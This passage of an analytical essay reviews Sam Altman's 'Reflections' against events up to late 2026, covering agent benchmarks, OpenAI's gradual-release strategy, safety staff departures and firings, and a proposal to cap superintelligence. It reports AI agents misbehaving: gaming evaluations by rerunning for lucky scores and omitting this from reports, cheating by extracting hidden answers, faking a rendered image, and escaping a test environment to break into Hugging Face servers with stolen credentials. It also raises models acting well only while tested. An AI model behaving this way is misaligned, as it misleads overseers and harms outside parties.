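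In Epoch AI's experiment, by contrast, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their notes showed that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its final report, and Sol left them out. Marcus's explanation about missing database records doesn't account for this behaviour, but his conclusion that people can't simply trust the output still holds, because somebody has to check all of it.

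Whether OpenAI has now built AGI again depends on the definition. Latent.Space reported that "Greg", presumably Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that AGI was here, and its own testers called Astra a "fully capable" AI engineer. That would meet Altman's "AGI-ish" standard. Mollick used a stricter standard, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. OpenAI's usual definition is stricter still, and the evidence on paid work shows that no public model has met it.

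As a claim about method, Altman's sentence has therefore held up better than Marcus's reply. OpenAI kept improving its reasoning models, which now do things that many experts in 2025 thought were far off. But this doesn't prove that the company already had everything it needed. Latent.Space describes Astra as "lightly looped", which suggests that OpenAI changed the model's internal design as well as its scale. Altman was right about the general approach, but he overstated how much he knew about carrying it out.

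### Agents at work in 2025

Altman wrote that in 2025 the first agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". These are separate claims, because a company can use agents without getting much more done.

On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders. Codex, which could work on several programming tasks at once, followed in May, and ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browsing with research tools, followed in July. People paid for these products and used them for real work, so agents did join the workforce in a loose sense, though they did parts of jobs under supervision and were not much like new colleagues.

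The best broad measure of what agents could do that year is the Remote Labor Index. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) uses 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Half the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Each agent got the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

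The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 1.7% and ChatGPT agent 1.3%, according to Hills, in *Researchers Find AI Agents Fail at Most Real-World Remote Work Tasks*. The index probably understates the agents' usefulness to companies, because it counts only complete projects and leaves out back-end programming, one of the things they did best. But it also leaves out projects that require talking to people, which would have lowered the agents' scores.

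Programming was the obvious place to look for a larger effect. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The tools slowed the developers down by 19%, a figure also reported in *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so companies' impressions of their own productivity may be unreliable too.

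The trial was small and mostly tested coding assistants from before Codex. Experts working on familiar code also have less to gain from help than beginners do. METR was running a longer follow-up by the autumn, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Even so, neither study offers evidence that agents had materially changed what companies produced, and a few months of better tools at the end of the year could hardly have done so across the economy.

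### Agents at work in 2026

Agents have improved greatly since then, especially in software. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that this length rose from 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 to about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours in early 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the estimates are METR's.

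These numbers have become harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

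In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its coding agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself*). The first figure doesn't measure how much of that work was useful, but so much activity has very likely changed at least OpenAI's own output materially.

Agents have also improved at freelance work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen from 2.5% to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase came from better tools and a larger budget, which was up to $150 per project for the leading model, Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. In one architecture project, it delivered a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture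 of the finished room.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were no more likely to fail at projects that had taken people longer. We therefore can't infer much from METR's task lengths about work outside software. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that a high score on the index would not mean that agents could replace whole professions, because its projects are well defined and self-contained in a way that most jobs are not.

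Epoch AI tried to get closer to an actual job by giving models its own staff's tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but their work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models. Epoch AI had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models in a later round, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

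Hong and colleagues think this may explain why AI's effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. If a person has to check and repair everything an agent produces, the company saves less time than the agent's speed would suggest. They expect a much larger effect as models reach the human standard on more tasks. Research by OpenAI and Upwork, summarized in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, found that companies' demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. However, both companies have a financial interest in that finding, and a shift in demand doesn't necessarily mean that output has risen.

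Altman's forecast that the first agents would start work in 2025 was right, if modest. His forecast that they would materially change companies' output that year was too early. Agents now seem to have had that effect at OpenAI, and probably at other companies whose main product is software, but for most companies there is still no good evidence either way.

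## The turn to superintelligence and the dispute over safety

"Reflections" repeats OpenAI's stated mission, which is about AGI. But it was new in January 2025 for the company's chief executive to name superintelligence as its next aim. He justified this entirely by the benefits of faster science and the abundance he expected it to bring.

Altman had written about superintelligence before, but more as a problem to manage than as a goal. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a May 2023 post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also predicted astonishing economic growth, but they concluded that "we have to get it right" because superintelligence would be very hard to prevent. They wrote that the cost of building it was falling every year and more groups were trying, so stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

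Altman's earliest writing on the subject was much darker. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, posted in early 2015 before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He was still warning of extinction in May 2023, when he joined other technologists in comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*).

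"Reflections" doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, though in the Bloomberg interview Altman said that he still had "roughly the same short-, medium- and long-term risk profiles" and that the long-term risks were real. A company anniversary post is perhaps not the obvious place for such warnings, but Altman also used it to announce the new aim.

### The argument for gradual release

Altman's answer to the dangers of AI in "Reflections" is for OpenAI to release a system while it is still fairly weak, so that people, employers and lawmakers can adjust to it. The company then sees how people use and misuse the system, corrects what it can and releases a more capable one. Altman adds that this experience should guide research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

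The best argument for this method is that the alternative looks worse. A company that kept its systems secret until it thought they were safe would have to foresee every problem by itself, and society would then meet a very powerful system all at once. Hundreds of millions of users will find faults that a company's testers miss, and faults in a weak system are usually easy to fix. OpenAI has also misjudged danger before a release. In 2019 it was so nervous about GPT-2, an early language model, that it released the model in stages. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that worry "misplaced" but says it led OpenAI to discover gradual release.

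Altman and Brockman made a similar argument in May 2024, writing that there was "no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI" and that empirical understanding could help. In *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, Neowin took them to mean that testing real products is better than trying to anticipate a hypothetical future system.

All of this depends on each step being small enough for society to survive the mistakes, and on the lessons from one system applying to the next. Mowshowitz disputes the second assumption. He doesn't think anyone can align superintelligent systems "primarily by reacting to problems you observe in present systems." He says little about why, but the usual reason is that people can catch a weak system misbehaving, while a much more capable one might recognize a test and behave well until the test ended.

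He also argues that gradual release drives the race between AI companies forward, and that a series of small steps can stop people from noticing how much has changed. If he is right about the second point, Altman's argument is considerably weaker, because people who don't notice a change won't use the time to adapt to it.

Mowshowitz's bluntest complaint is that Altman says little about long-term risk. He found only two sentences on safety in the essay worth quoting. When Bloomberg's interviewer asked directly about the dangers, Altman said he expected serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology. He said the long-term risks were hard to imagine precisely, and that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn." That claim goes further than the essay, which calls gradual release the "best" way to make AI safe and also mentions alignment research.

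Even so, Mowshowitz guesses that gradual release had been "net good for safety" up to that point. His disagreement with Altman is therefore mostly about systems that didn't exist yet, and a good record with chatbots can't settle it.

An incident in 2026 showed that releasing products slowly also does little to prevent harm that starts inside a company's own tests. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. Altman's defenders could fairly reply that people learned about a dangerous tendency from a real system before it did something worse, and that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate.

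### The safety staff who left

Altman attributes departures from OpenAI to its growth, writing in "Reflections" that teams turn over as a company gets bigger and "interests naturally diverge." Growth must explain many of the departures, since OpenAI had gone from a research lab to a huge consumer business in two years. But Mowshowitz objects that this explanation doesn't address people's main concern, that OpenAI had lost almost all of its senior safety researchers, including some at the level of co-founder.

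The best-known case is the superalignment team, which OpenAI created in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Sutskever and fellow researcher Jan Leike led it. A few months later, Jackson recalls, the company acknowledged that it still didn't know "how to reliably steer and control superhuman AI systems". Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and gave its work to other research groups. Eight months later, Altman announced that OpenAI was now aiming for superintelligence.

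Leike gave his reasons publicly, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024) and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He soon joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own AI company, so Altman's remark about colleagues who "split off and become competitors" fits them both. "Diverging interests" might blandly describe Leike's complaint, but it leaves out what the disagreement was about.

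Altman's account of OpenAI's recruiting has the same problem. He told Bloomberg that the pitch was "just come build AGI". Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI had also promised to build it safely, as a nonprofit, and that many of those who left had joined for that reason. They would see a shift towards products as more than a growing pain.

### Altman's later essays

Altman's next essay, "Three Observations" (February 2025), was mostly about economics. He argued that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of extra intelligence grows much faster than the intelligence itself. He expected some unpopular decisions about safety but wanted to lean towards giving individuals more power. He emphasized the danger of authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance.

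In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), Altman wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had started, and described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else. The essay was more specific about safety than "Reflections". He wanted to solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he didn't say how anyone would know the problem was solved.

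Altman was still optimistic in OpenAI's anniversary essay *Ten years* (December 2025), writing that the company now had "a shot to succeed at our mission."

*Our principles*, from April 2026, made larger changes. Altman kept gradual release and called it one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out, but wrote that it was not meant as "our only safety strategy" and that OpenAI also had to make the systems themselves safe. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work." He could also imagine giving up some of users' freedom for more resilience, by which he meant society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. These statements answer part of Mowshowitz's criticism and are in tension with Altman's 2025 claim that shipping products was the only way.

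Human control also became a more prominent theme. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". TechRadar's report *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* takes its headline from a 2026 note by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a program manager who had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

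OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The three researchers denied wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but wouldn't put in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported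 it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they also denied leaking a story about the Astra model being harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their own work.

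Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. But if the letter is correct that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, it is harder to accept that Korbak broke a clear one. Like the former board when it fired Altman, OpenAI made a general accusation about trust without giving examples. The three researchers worried that staff who didn't know what was allowed would stop raising concerns. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

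### The November 2026 proposal

On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, a statement that would not have fit in "Reflections".

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports two principles for these limits. They can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, the problem Korbak and Balesni had been working on.

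OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* keeps much of "Reflections". It still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", partly because of what AI can do for science, and progress would still come in steps. But the proposal requires evidence of safety first, whereas under gradual release OpenAI learns how to make a system safer after putting it into the world. The proposal's limits also apply to how capable a system is, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it, so they would cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

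Altman and Brockman also no longer treat alignment as sufficient. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This brings Altman closer to his fears of 2015. Unless the other companies and governments agree to the limits, it is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 argument that superintelligence was nearly impossible to stop.

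OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed this a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. But reasoning models improve through training that rewards correct answers rather than better predictions of text, so a model could become much more capable without its perplexity changing much.

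The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) joked that Altman seemed to wish for somebody who could do something about it.

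That is a little unfair. OpenAI says it did stop training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that stopping had "a real competitive cost". But Downes is right that a limit means little if the companies can raise it whenever they feel confident enough.

Governments would probably have to set any binding limits. In April 2026, OpenAI published policy ideas for superintelligence, including auditing and incident reporting. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called them a real improvement on the company's earlier documents. He also pointed to lobbying by Leading the Future, a political group that supports policies friendly to the AI industry. Brockman, who co-wrote the November proposal, is one of the group's leading donors.
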